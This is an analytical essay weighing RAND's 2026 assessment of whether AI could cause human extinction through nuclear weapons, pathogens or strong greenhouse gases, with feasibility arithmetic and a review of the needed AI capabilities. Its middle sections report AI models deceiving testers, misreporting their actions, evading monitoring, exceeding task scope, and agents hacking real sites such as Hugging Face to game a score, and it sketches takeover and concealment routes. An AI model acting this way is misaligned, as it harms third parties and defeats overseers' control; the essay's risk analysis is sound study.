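In the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), Vermeer objects that every prediction of extinction from AI "involves critical untestable assumptions". His own claim about heating is unusually easy to test. He writes that a few hundred million tonnes of the stronger greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic people make in a year, would leave no environment where humans could survive.

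If somebody released 300 megatons of these gases, they would make up about 59 parts per billion of the atmosphere by mass, since the atmosphere has a mass of about 5.1 billion megatons. Climate scientists measure concentration by number of molecules, and a typical molecule of these gases is about five times as heavy as the average molecule of air. The concentration would therefore be about 12 parts per billion, or 12,000 parts per trillion.

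*AIRCC-Clim* (2021), which describes a simple climate model, gives a forcing of 0.00052 W/m² per part per trillion for one of the strongest gases. The forcing would therefore be

12,000 × 0.00052 ≈ 6 W/m²

and a slightly stronger gas might bring it to 7. Multiplying by *λ* gives about 5°C of eventual warming. The table shows how the result changes with the mass and with the uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds.

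| Mass released | Forcing | Central estimate of warming | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megatons | 2 W/m² | 1.5°C | 1 to 2.5°C |
| 300 megatons | 6 W/m² | 5°C | 3 to 8°C |
| 500 megatons | 10 W/m² | 8°C | 5 to 13°C |

This warming would add to the nearly 1.5°C that people have already caused. Even so, the central estimate for 300 megatons is below the level at which Sherwood and Huber expected the first regions to become intolerable. Billions of people might die as harvests failed and the tropics emptied, but by this calculation large regions would remain habitable, contrary to Vermeer's claim.

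The linear formula may even overstate the warming an attacker could cause. Modellers use it for concentrations of a few parts per trillion. At 12,000 parts per trillion, a single gas would already absorb much of the available heat in its strongest band, so each further tonne would add less warming.

*Possible Mitigation of Global Cooling due to Supervolcanic Eruption* uses a simple climate model to test whether people could offset volcanic cooling of several degrees by releasing fluorinated gases. It finds that they would need gigatons of gas, or thousands of megatons, which also makes a few hundred megatons seem low for sterilising a planet. However, the two figures are not directly comparable, because a gas suited to offsetting a volcano would have to leave the atmosphere as the volcanic cooling faded.

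### What could close the gap

Vermeer's article doesn't specify a gas, temperature or feedback, so a reader can't reconstruct how his team got from the mass to an uninhabitable Earth. That outcome would require either a larger mass, whose effect the table shows, or a much stronger climate response than the simple rule assumes.

Some feedbacks could do little until the planet reaches a certain temperature, then take effect abruptly. In 2019, Tapio Schneider and colleagues simulated the low clouds that cover much of the subtropical ocean and reflect sunlight. The clouds broke up when carbon dioxide passed about 1,200 parts per million, adding about 8°C of global warming. Today's carbon dioxide plus a forcing of 6 W/m² is equivalent to about 1,200 parts per million. If the result applied to the real Earth, 300 megatons could cause about 13°C of warming instead of 5°C.

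The simulation covered only a small patch of atmosphere and represented the rest of the climate crudely, so the threshold could be well above or below the estimate. Warming of 13°C would bring temperatures within or just above the range of the warm period 50 million years ago, when mammals lived near the poles. Human extinction is much easier to imagine with that much warming, but this doesn't establish that it would happen.

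For heat alone to kill everyone, the climate would probably have to shift into a different state. In 2016, Max Popp and colleagues found such a state in simulations of a planet covered entirely by ocean. Beyond a certain forcing, changes in the planet's clouds pushed the average sea-surface temperature above 57°C, too hot for anyone to live outdoors. But a planet without continents is a poor model of Earth, and according to most of the literature, it is very unlikely that people could trigger a runaway greenhouse effect with greenhouse gases.

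RAND's verdict is therefore defensible for the class of gases in general, because no physical limit would keep the heating survivable if someone could keep adding more. But for a few hundred megatons, the verdict holds only if there is a strong feedback that scientists haven't confirmed.

### Industrial scale and time

The comparison with plastic makes the task sound easier than it is. The world makes more than 400 million tonnes of plastic a year, but building the factories took decades, and plastic comes mainly from oil and gas, which people already extract in enormous quantities.

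World emissions of the very long-lived fluorinated gases are about 30,000 tonnes a year. At that rate, it would take 10,000 years to release 300 million tonnes. Refrigerants add several hundred thousand tonnes a year, but most are weaker greenhouse gases and break down within decades, so they wouldn't accumulate in the same way.

An attacker would therefore have to expand the industry. If annual output started at 30,000 tonnes and grew by 10% a year, cumulative output would reach 300 megatons after about 73 years. By then, the industry would be making nearly 30 million tonnes a year, about a thousand times its present output, and commercial demand would not explain the growth. Doubling output every year would cut the time to about 13 years, but no heavy industry has sustained that growth rate at anything like this scale.

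The supply of fluorine is another obstacle. Fluorine makes up about four fifths of the weight of these gases, so 300 million tonnes of them would contain about 240 million tonnes of fluorine. Companies mine about 9 million tonnes of fluorspar, the main ore, each year, and roughly half of that is fluorine. At that rate, the attacker would need all the fluorine mined worldwide for more than 50 years. Known reserves contain about 150 million tonnes of fluorine, although companies would look for more if demand rose.

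Proposals to warm Mars with these gases face the same problem. *Terraforming Mars* (2026) cites an estimate that this might take about 100,000 megatons of fluorine, which it describes as far beyond near-term industrial capability. Heating the Earth would take several hundred times less fluorine, but still far more than industry now handles.

Once the gas was in the air, the oceans would delay the heating. Roughly half of the eventual warming might appear within a decade or two, and the rest over centuries. This delay would give people some time to move, build shelters or try to cool the planet.

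### Why the atmosphere would give the attacker away

Vermeer says that an AI would have to evade international monitoring. Governments of industrialised countries report their emissions of these gases to the United Nations, and an attacker could try to falsify these reports. Atmospheric measurements would be harder to falsify, because winds mix a long-lived gas around the world within a year or two, and independent scientists at stations on several continents regularly measure these gases in parts per trillion.

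Once an attacker had released 1% of the 300 megatons, the concentration would have risen by about 120 parts per trillion, ten times the present level of one of the most common of these gases. The forcing would be about 0.06 W/m², and the warming about 0.05°C. Scientists would therefore see an extraordinary rise in concentration while the warming was still too small for anyone to feel.

Scientists have detected a much smaller breach. In 2018, a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that annual emissions of CFC-11, an ozone-damaging gas that governments had agreed to stop producing, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. A release of 300 megatons would be about 23,000 times that increase.

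The case also shows the limits of monitoring. Several years passed between the rise in emissions and the public report, and they fell because governments had a treaty, the Montreal Protocol, and were willing to enforce it. An attacker who stockpiled the gas and released it all at once would leave no gradual rise to detect. But producing the stockpile would still require the same minerals and factories, which the attacker would have to hide.

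None of this would help against an AI that had already taken control of human institutions, since it would have no need to hide.

### What AI would add

According to The Sociable, the team lists three minimum capabilities for this scenario: organising chemical manufacturing on a large scale, hiding the purpose and effects of the work, and having extinction as an objective. The list does not include new scientific knowledge. Chemists already know these gases and companies already sell them, so a model that was brilliant at chemistry would remove none of the main obstacles. This is an important difference from pathogens, where a shortage of expertise helps hold attackers back.

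An AI might be able to pursue this project more patiently than people could. A human group would have to recruit new members for decades to a project that would kill their own children, and any member could expose it. An AI system that lasted that long could keep the same aim and would not need a climate in which people can live, though it would still need electricity, spare parts and cooling for its computers on a hotter planet. Whether it could also deceive the people running the factories would depend on its general capabilities, and nothing about greenhouse gases would make that deception easier.

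RAND's finding that AI's role is "unclear" therefore seems right. The scenario is evidence that humanity could make its planet far less habitable, but it is weaker evidence that AI would be decisive. Vermeer's recommendation to restrict globe-heating chemicals makes sense either way, and it has a precedent. Schwieterman and colleagues note that the Montreal Protocol and its amendments have dramatically reduced the use of a related group of gases.

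### Cooling the planet and then stopping

Most discussion of geoengineering is about cooling the planet rather than heating it. Solar geoengineering would do this by reflecting a little more sunlight back to space. The leading proposal, stratospheric aerosol injection, would use aircraft to spread tiny reflective particles high in the atmosphere.

The particles typically stay there for 12 to 18 months (Roberts, 2026, *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?*), so somebody would have to keep replacing them. If the flights stopped while the greenhouse gases remained, the warming the particles had hidden would return quickly, which researchers call termination shock. Truthdig's *Using Aerosols as Planetary 'Sunscreen' Would Be Huge Risk* reports a study that found warming could resume at up to ten times its normal speed. For example, if a programme had been hiding 2°C of warming and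 it all returned within a decade, temperatures would rise about seven times as fast as they have recently.

A short interruption of the programme would do little harm. *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* (Tang and Kemp, 2021) describes a buffer of several months during which somebody could restart it and avoid the shock. Rich countries would have a strong incentive to do so, and if one stopped, others could take over. The danger is an event that leaves nobody able to fly the aircraft for years.

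Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra described such a sequence in 2013. A war or pandemic causes society to collapse, the cooling programme stops, and rapid warming hits people already struggling to survive. They called this a double catastrophe and thought human extinction was among the plausible worst cases. In the three-stage model, the programme would raise *e*, the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone, without starting the catastrophe.

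Unlike RAND's scenarios, a double catastrophe does not require anyone to intend extinction. The people who built the programme would have been trying to help, and the war that stopped it might have been an accident. But stopping the programme cannot warm the world beyond what greenhouse gases would have caused anyway. The extra harm comes from the speed of the warming, which gives farmers and ecosystems less time to adjust, and from its timing, on top of a war.

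Tang and Kemp consider this dormant danger the greatest concern about aerosol injection. They think the direct effects are unlikely to be catastrophic, though they cannot rule out an ecological surprise. They also warn that an injection programme could make a nuclear war worse, because soot might cool the planet for several years and, after it cleared, survivors could face the warming that the aerosols had hidden.

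The more warming the programme masks, the worse the shock would be. Tang and Kemp expect negligible risks from a small, well-coordinated programme, but call that scenario optimistic. In *Planetary Power*, Lazard (2026) finds that states and companies increasingly seem to pursue these technologies for strategic advantage while regulation lags, which makes coordination harder to rely on.

If somebody released hundreds of megatons of strong greenhouse gases, governments would probably try to offset the heating with reflective particles. They would then have to replace the particles every year or so for thousands of years, because the gases last that long. If a collapse interrupted this work, most of the heat could return within decades.

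## What an AI would need to be able to do

RAND's team judged that an AI system would need four things to cause extinction, whichever of the three technologies it used. The first is the objective of causing extinction. The second is control of the machinery behind the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants. The third is the ability to persuade or deceive people, to get their help and to stay hidden for long enough. The fourth is the ability to keep running without human maintainers, because the AI would need to act again to kill the survivors after society had started to collapse.

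Vermeer adds in Scientific American that somebody could plausibly build an AI that has all of them, perhaps unintentionally.

One plausible route to extinction without a condition is enough to refute the claim that the condition is necessary. People could meet some of the conditions in the AI's place. A person can have the objective while an AI does the planning, or open a valve for an AI that cannot operate it. RAND's list is therefore easier to defend as conditions that the people and machines involved must meet together than as conditions that the AI must meet alone.

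### Who supplies the objective

RAND's condition, as The Sociable quotes the report, is that "an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome". That actor could be a person. An overview by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with the worst outcomes of AI, calls such cases "misuse risks". One of its examples is people waging a war of extinction with AI systems that do exactly what their owners want.

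The objective is the easiest of the four conditions for a person to supply. In April 2023, an anonymous user told an early AI agent, nicknamed ChaosGPT, to destroy humanity. It searched the web for powerful weapons, posted on Twitter and harmed nobody. Companies train their models to refuse such requests, but people who have their own copy of a model can often remove that training.

The main protection is that hardly anyone wants everyone dead, and those who do need accomplices. An obedient AI could weaken this protection by doing the accomplices' work. If each member of a plot has a 5% chance per year of confessing or making a mistake that exposes it, a plot with 100 members has a 0.6% chance of staying secret for a year (0.95^100), while one with three members has an 86% chance. These numbers are invented, but a smaller group is more likely to keep its secret, and its advantage grows with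 every year the project takes.

Extinction might also happen without anyone intending it. According to later RAND work, people might be unable to contain even the first mirror bacterium. If so, a laboratory using AI for ordinary research could start an extreme catastrophe by mistake, though nobody knows whether it would kill everyone. An AI might also cause extinction as a side effect of pursuing some other goal, a possibility that RAND's three scenarios leave out.

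### What tests say about the aims of AI systems

Axios reports that experts generally agree today's chatbots are not plotting to end the world. The evidence from 2026 is of a much milder problem, in which AI agents sometimes go beyond what people have authorised while pursuing their assigned tasks.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor, and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to exceed the scope of its tasks without checking back for instructions.

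The problem came with an improvement that customers want. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to build an agent that pushes through obstacles but stays within its permitted scope. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to train for persistence, but a persistent agent may try to get around restrictions as it would other obstacles.

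Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI plans to find the cause and train later versions of the same underlying model to behave correctly. That may work. According to the OpenAI safety overview, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, was less likely overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. The overview also reports that GPT-6 Astra could evade some of the company's monitoring, though mostly in tests that instructed it to try.

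A real incident in July 2026 fits the same pattern. OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It judged that they were mainly trying to understand how they were being scored.

Hundreds of agents attacked a real company for a test score. This is good evidence that a harmless assignment doesn't guarantee harmless behaviour, but weak evidence that an AI would aim for extinction, because an agent pursuing a high score needs people to run the test. RAND's pathogen scenario also requires an AI to hold its aim through many separate steps, and an agent pursuing a score stops when the evaluation ends.

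### Breaking into networks

The second condition concerns cyber-physical systems, meaning machinery that software controls. AI systems have improved quickly on the software side. OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "critical" level for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), such a model can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

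The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated networks before its release. It counted how often the model carried out a supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software they rely on, although nobody had sanctioned one. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* gives the results:

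| Model | Runs with a completed attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (smaller set of tests) | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

In some runs, Astra continued even after being told that anything not listed was out of bounds. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was outside the permitted scope and took it anyway.

This finding and OpenAI's finding that Astra violates restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol could both be true. AISI counted completed attacks, and a more capable model will complete more of them even if it doesn't attempt more. OpenAI was also describing its alignment evaluations as a whole, while AISI was describing one kind of scenario.

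AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, so they don't show how often the public version would behave this way. The institute also acknowledged that awareness of being in a simulation could have influenced the model. A model might attack more freely if it thinks its targets are imaginary, or behave unusually well if it suspects a test, so it is unclear which way this would skew the results.

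Real events have removed some of that doubt. Besides Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents broke into Australia's Medicare public health insurance system and a German coding forum, and they targeted websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Engadget. OpenAI also found more than 50 cases in which agents had posted users' images to photo-sharing websites. In all of these cases the agents reached computers and data but did not run physical machinery.

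### Why a network is not a factory

An intruder who breaks into a chemical company's network usually starts in the office systems that handle email and invoices. Many companies keep the computers that run their machinery on a separate network. An intruder who reaches that network can send commands to particular pumps and valves, but not to mechanical safety devices such as pressure-relief valves. Operators who notice strange readings can also stop the process by hand.

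An intruder might still damage the plant with a few wrong commands. Using the plant to make something is much harder, because production needs regular deliveries of raw materials, cleaning, laboratory checks and someone to replace worn seals.

Arithmetic shows the difference. An intruder can try many times and needs to succeed only once. If each attempt has a 1% chance, the probability that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is

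1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.993

A manufacturer needs every step to work. If each of 500 steps has a 99% chance of working, the probability that all of them do is

0.99^500 ≈ 0.007

An intruder who can make many attempts will probably get in, even if nearly all of them fail. Manufacturing depends on many steps all working, so something will probably go wrong even if each step nearly always succeeds. Factories recover from most faults because people notice and repair them, and an AI would need those people or equally skilled robots.

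In a 2026 CNN article carried by Scripps News, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, gives the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities but had to be carried in on a USB drive. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, says in the same article that designs for chemical weapons are openly available, but the weapons are rare because laws and police control the supply of what people would need to make them.

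These arguments work well against an AI that has to break into systems, but less well against one that people have given access. Companies want AI systems to run purchasing, scheduling and machinery because it saves money, and an AI already doing this would not need to attack anything. AISI's tests and the Hugging Face incident provide little evidence about this route, which depends on how much control businesses hand over and whether they could take it back.

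An AI could also act on the physical world through robots. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that an attacker could exploit a weakness shared by many robots to control them all at once. They think a single software update might be enough to put millions of robots under an adversary's control. They recommend designing robots for safety from the start and preferring specialised ones. A hijacked robot can do only what its body allows, so a warehouse robot that can only lift boxes would be much less useful to an attacker than a humanoid.

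### Helpers who don't know what they are helping

RAND's third condition combines two abilities, getting people to act and keeping them from finding out. An AI that already controlled a country would need neither, since it could give orders openly. An AI with enough capable robots would still have to hide, but it would not need human help.

An AI that starts with neither power nor robots could get people to act for it. The Existential Risk Observatory argues in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI could steal money and hire them. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, told CNN that scientists already discuss with AI systems which experiments to run, so he finds it easy to imagine a much smarter system tricking a scientist.

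People can help to make a weapon without knowing it. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, tens of thousands of workers helped to enrich uranium during the Second World War, and most learned what it was for only after the United States bombed Hiroshima. But they trusted the government that employed them, and military guards enforced the secrecy. Even so, Soviet spies found out. The scientists in charge also knew the purpose, whereas in a project run by an AI, no person would have to know the whole plan. However, the AI would have no guards, at least at first, and its workers could ask questions or search for answers online.

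The Observatory's criticism is partly unfair to RAND. According to The Sociable's summary of the report, an AI could get its physical capabilities from "the assistance of humans or the availability of generally capable robotics". Human helpers can therefore do the work of robots while society still functions, but this becomes difficult once the helpers are dying or have realised what they did.

### How persuasive AI has become

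*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026), a preprint by researchers at AISI and the University of Oxford, provides the best recent evidence on persuasion. It found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donation result is more relevant here because donors took action rather than just changing an answer on a survey.

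Donating to charity is still a small and respectable act, so the donor has no reason to be suspicious, and the conversation ends there. An AI that wanted a chemist to do something dangerous would have to overcome the chemist's training and conscience, and probably questions from colleagues. The study makes it more plausible that an AI could recruit unwitting helpers for tasks that look harmless. It is much weaker evidence that an AI could recruit people who understand what they are doing.

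An AI would also have to keep its deception going until the work was done. If a project had a 1% chance of discovery each month, six months of work would have a 94% chance of staying secret. Releasing 300 megatons of heating gases would take about 13 years if output doubled every year, and the chance of staying hidden that long would be 21%. If output grew by 10% a year, it would take about 73 years, and the chance would be about 1 in 6,700. The same skill at deception could therefore be enough to hide work on a pathogen but far too little to hide the release of heating gases, even without counting the risk that scientists would detect the gas by measuring the atmosphere.

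Tests in 2026 found that models can mislead people. GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its own actions, and GPT-6 Astra deceived software developers in AISI's simulations. In the real world, the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not stay hidden for long. According to OpenAI's August 2026 account, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

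We know only about the incidents that somebody noticed, so the record is less reassuring than it seems. Rai reports that OpenAI was still reviewing what its newer models had done during testing and said it could uncover more cases. An agent that is hard to detect would be missing, so we can't use the record to judge how good the best deceivers are.

### Does the AI have to survive?

RAND's fourth condition arises because an AI that killed most people could stop working before it had killed everyone. In the report's pathogen scenario, so many people die that "the infrastructure that AI currently depends on for functionality would almost certainly shut down", as The Sociable quotes it. Isolated communities would still be alive at that point.

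This argument is strong if the first act leaves survivors whom the AI has to pursue, but it fails if the first act is enough by itself. Strong greenhouse gases stay in the air for thousands of years, so an AI that had released enough of them would not need to keep running. It would need people only until the release, while society still functioned. The Sociable's list of minimum capabilities for this scenario omits the ability to run without maintainers, which seems right, although the overall list includes it as a requirement for all three scenarios.

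The same reasoning could apply to a pathogen that lived in soil and water and could reach isolated communities without being carried there by travellers. With an ordinary human disease, the AI would have to act again. Nuclear weapons would require the most follow-up, because even using the world's entire arsenal would leave perhaps a billion people alive.

An AI would have to be indifferent to its own survival to choose a plan that would also destroy it. Many researchers expect capable systems to protect themselves, because a system can't pursue its goal once it stops working. But that reason doesn't apply if the goal will be achieved without the system. Being software wouldn't make such a plan unusually hard for an AI to accept, and people have carried out suicide attacks for causes they expected others to continue.

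An AI could also get around the condition by keeping its human maintainers until the end. If it had lasting control, as the Existential Risk Observatory imagines, it could have people run the power stations while it eliminated everyone else. It would then have to manage without them only for the last step, and if its goals didn't require it to keep running afterwards, it would never need robots that could replace them. The difficulty would then lie in gaining control, and the plan assumes that the last workers would keep working.

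### How long computers would last

Electricity is the most urgent problem for an AI that does have to outlive its maintainers. Backup generators at a data centre typically have fuel for one to three days. Gas-fired power stations depend on a continuous supply of gas through pipelines, while coal-fired ones usually store enough coal for some weeks. Engineers also have to balance supply and demand on the grid, which can fail within minutes if it loses several large stations at once.

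Dams and solar panels could last longer. A server with eight powerful AI chips draws about 10 kilowatts. Solar panels produce on average about a fifth of their maximum output, so around 50 kilowatts of panels, covering roughly the area of a tennis court, could supply it, with batteries for the night. The largest models may need several such servers, but an AI that had prepared could keep running on a small scale after the grid failed.

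Its parts would then wear out. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that faulty chips and faulty memory on the chips interrupted its training run 220 times in 54 days. The run used 16,384 chips. If every one of those faults had permanently disabled a chip, about 9% would fail each year, and the share still working after *t* years would be 0.91^*t*:

| Time without replacements | Share of chips still working | Left from 1 million |
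|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 91% | 910,000 |
| 10 years | 39% | 390,000 |
| 30 years | 6% | 59,000 |
| 100 years | 0.008% | 80 |

The 9% is probably too high for new chips, because some faults go away after a restart and idle or lightly used chips should last longer. It is probably too low for old chips. Fans, power supplies and batteries would also fail, many of them within 10 to 15 years.

By this estimate, an AI with stored power and spare parts could keep running for years after its maintainers died. That might be long enough to pursue survivors whose locations it knew, but not for a century-long search, because almost no working equipment would be left by the end.

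To last that long, the AI would have to make new chips. Factories in Taiwan produce around 90% of the most advanced ones. These factories rely on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Each of its most advanced machines contains more than 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries. The AI would need to keep much of this industry running, along with the mines and chemical plants that supply it, or build a simpler industry that made slower chips.

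### How far robots have come

Robots could do this work if they were capable and numerous enough. Factories had about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. But most are arms that repeat a few movements in a fixed place, and people install, program and repair them.

Vermeer and colleagues expect a generally capable robot to be plausible in the near future, if developers first create an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. They say many problems must be solved before the AI models that control robots are practical. They cite a 2024 forecast by the Special Competitive Studies Program, an American policy group, that widespread use of humanoid robots within a decade looked "increasingly feasible". Nobody has robots that build one another. Scripps News points out that Elon Musk has repeatedly missed his own dates for selling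 his company's humanoid robot, Optimus, to consumers.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers such robots the decisive step. He told CNN that once machines can build power plants, factories and more machines, people may, without noticing, lose the ability to turn the AI off. Robots would have to handle every step from ore to finished machine, and much of that capability is missing today.

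Some tasks need far less than that. A commenter on the Observatory's reply argues that existing drones could do much of the physical work of an attack. That may be true, but flying somewhere and dropping something is much simpler than replacing a transformer in a flooded substation. Robots that could start a catastrophe will therefore probably exist long before robots that could keep an AI running after one.

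### How the conditions combine

If an AI needs all four capabilities, it might seem that the chance of its having them must be tiny. Suppose that each has a 10% chance of appearing by some date. If they were independent, the chance of all four would be

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 10,000

But these four abilities are not independent, because an AI that became much better at planning would probably also become better at persuasion, intrusion and designing robots. If all four always arrived together, the chance would be 10%, a thousand times higher than if they were independent. The true chance should lie between these two figures, but nobody has the data to say where.

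One capability can also substitute for another. An AI that can persuade an engineer to run a machine doesn't need to control the machine itself, and an AI with good robots has less need to persuade people. A government that checked only whether a single model had all four capabilities could miss the danger from a model that relied on people for the ones it lacked.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of experts, says that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios. They would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The report came out in February, and the incidents of the following summer make its judgement about access to real-world systems look less certain. Those incidents did not show that people had lost the ability to turn systems off.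 After another agent got through a gap in its network restrictions in September, OpenAI stopped the training run and paused tool use by its most capable systems, Digital Trends reports.

The uneven progress matters for comparing the technologies because each depends on the four conditions to a different degree. The last column of the table covers a group of people attempting the same thing without AI.

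| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pathogens | Strong greenhouse gases | Does it also bind human attackers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective of extinction | Needed, by the AI or a person, because survivors would have to be pursued | Needed for ordinary pathogens, perhaps not for one that spreads through the environment | Needed, since nobody would make so much gas for another reason | Yes |
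| Control of physical systems | Launch systems, or the leaders who command them | A laboratory and a means of release, directly or through helpers | Mines and factories, for years or decades | Yes |
| Persuasion and concealment | Needed to deceive leaders or get past safeguards | Needed to recruit helpers and hide the preparations | Needed for the whole build-up, unless the attacker already holds power | Yes |
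| Running without human maintainers | Needed, and some other weapon as well | Needed if isolated communities survive | Not needed after the release | In another form: they must stay alive and supplied while they pursue survivors |

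## Routes to extinction that the three scenarios leave out

RAND's four conditions may not hold for routes to extinction that its team did not examine. Critics have suggested that an AI might take power first and kill people later, make the Earth uninhabitable unintentionally, invent a weapon nobody has thought of, or combine several known weapons.

### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory thinks RAND went wrong by asking how an AI could kill everyone directly. Conquerors seldom kill all their new subjects. They only have to show enough strength that further resistance looks pointless. The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' 9 million people, or one in 7,800, and led the country to surrender.

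An AI that had gained control could cause extinction by any method and over any length of time. It could order some people to kill others, or have a small group make weapons under a false pretext. It might not need weapons, because if it prevented every birth, the last people would die of old age in about 120 years. The limits RAND found, such as the number of warheads or the isolation of remote communities, would hardly constrain an AI with that much power and time.

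The Dutch example makes conquest look easier than it usually is. The bombing came after four days of fighting against a much larger army, which then occupied the country. German bombing killed more than 40,000 British civilians between September 1940 and May 1941, a share of the population about seven times as large as in the Dutch case, and Britain fought on. The Observatory expects an AI to need less force because it could manipulate social media and the press until people no longer wanted to resist. That might work, but the AI would still need robots or obedient people to run the country afterwards.

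The argument also changes the question. Permanent loss of control would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone stayed alive. It leads to extinction only if the AI goes on to kill everyone, so for this route

P(extinction) = P(control) × P(extinction | control)

If an AI had a 5% chance of taking control and a 20% chance of killing everyone once it had, the risk of extinction would be 1%. We can't learn much about the second probability from physics, because an AI with unlimited time in power would need no special weapon. That probability depends on the AI's goals and how long it stays in power. If its control had a 1% chance of failing each year, an AI that relied on preventing births would have a 30% chance of staying in power for the full 120 years.

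Still, the Observatory has found a gap. RAND's scenarios mostly test whether an AI could kill everyone while people might be able to stop it. An AI that people could no longer stop would face much weaker limits.

### Extinction as a side effect

Nate Soares told CNN, in the article carried by Scripps News, that an AI would not have to be malevolent to destroy humanity. If it did not care about people and had any goal that more computers would help it achieve, he expects it would transform the world into one where people couldn't survive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* considers this kind of harm the most important concern about superintelligence, and quotes Stephen Hawking's comparison with someone who builds a hydroelectric dam and floods an anthill without hating ants.

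However, dams have never threatened ants as a whole. People have unintentionally wiped out many species by clearing land, but most of those species lived in small areas. Widespread animals such as rats and crows have often done well alongside us. Humans live almost everywhere, so a side effect would have to reach almost everywhere to kill us all.

Covering all the world's agricultural land with solar panels would take an enormous industry. The panels would cover 48 million square kilometres and, at 40 watts per square metre averaged over day and night, supply about 1,900 trillion watts. That is roughly 100 times the 20 trillion watts or so that people use on average today. Starting from today's energy use, an industry would need more than 230 years to reach that level if it grew by 2% a year, but less than seven if it doubled every year. It might also cover the deserts before the farmland,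 because they are sunnier.

Energy from nuclear reactors would heat the planet directly. Using about 250 times as much energy as people use today would release 10 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, the same forcing as roughly 500 megatons of strong greenhouse gases. This would eventually warm the planet by about 8°C.

So the route is physically possible and, unlike RAND's three scenarios, would not need anyone to intend extinction. But it requires machines that build more machines much faster than human industry has ever grown. People would also have to be unable to stop this growth as it covered their fields, so the AI would probably have to take control first.

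### Technologies nobody has listed

Soares is more worried about an AI that could "start from almost nothing" and end up with its own nuclear weapons or something more advanced than about one that takes over existing nuclear weapons. The Observatory similarly objects that RAND gave no reason why a future AI should limit itself to three fields. In its view, RAND's researchers were trying to predict the plans of something vastly smarter than themselves.

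This objection has some historical support. A careful researcher in 1900 who listed every technology that might kill everyone would have left out nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, because scientists had not yet discovered nuclear fission or the structure of DNA. Any list made today could have similar gaps.

The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence if we assume that we can't currently conceive of one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* replies that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, and gives the example of viruses before modern medicine. That is true, but it only removes a reason for dismissing the threat and doesn't show how likely the threat is.

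Heidy Khlaaf wants claims to be falsifiable, because otherwise they resemble religious arguments. Eric Xing accepts appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence in casual conversation or a debate, but for legislation he wants a "chain of physical evidence" and measurable consequences.

The claim that some unknown technology could kill everyone does badly on Khlaaf's test, because however many technologies researchers ruled out, the danger could still lie in one they hadn't considered. But evidence can support a claim that nobody can disprove. Nobody could disprove that the Amazon contains undiscovered beetles, for example, and biologists are confident that it does because they keep finding new ones. There is much less evidence of this kind for deadly technologies. In more than a century, scientists have discovered only a few that people seriously consider threats to the species, and nobody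 has shown that any of them could kill every human.

People who fear an unlisted technology could make their claim easier to test by naming events they expect to see first. For example, an AI that could start from almost nothing would have to design complicated things correctly without years of experiments. Xing doubts that this is possible in biology, where a small mistake in sequence, temperature or timing can ruin the result. He says that if it were, drug design would be very easy. About nine in ten drug candidates that enter human trials now fail. If nearly all AI-designed candidates began to succeed, his objection would be much weaker.

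Bayes' rule shows how much such an event should change somebody's mind:

new odds = old odds × P(event | the route exists) / P(event | it does not)

Suppose a researcher thinks this success would have a 60% chance of occurring within ten years if AI could find an unlisted route to extinction, and a 20% chance if it couldn't. Seeing it in that time would triple the odds that such a route exists, and not seeing it would halve them. Someone who started at 5% would move to about 14% if it occurred and 2.6% if it didn't. These numbers are invented and people would dispute them, but the dispute would concern an event they could observe.

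Physical limits also provide evidence. Even an unknown machine would need energy and materials, give off heat and have to reach its victims, so researchers can check a speculative technology against these limits before anyone builds it.

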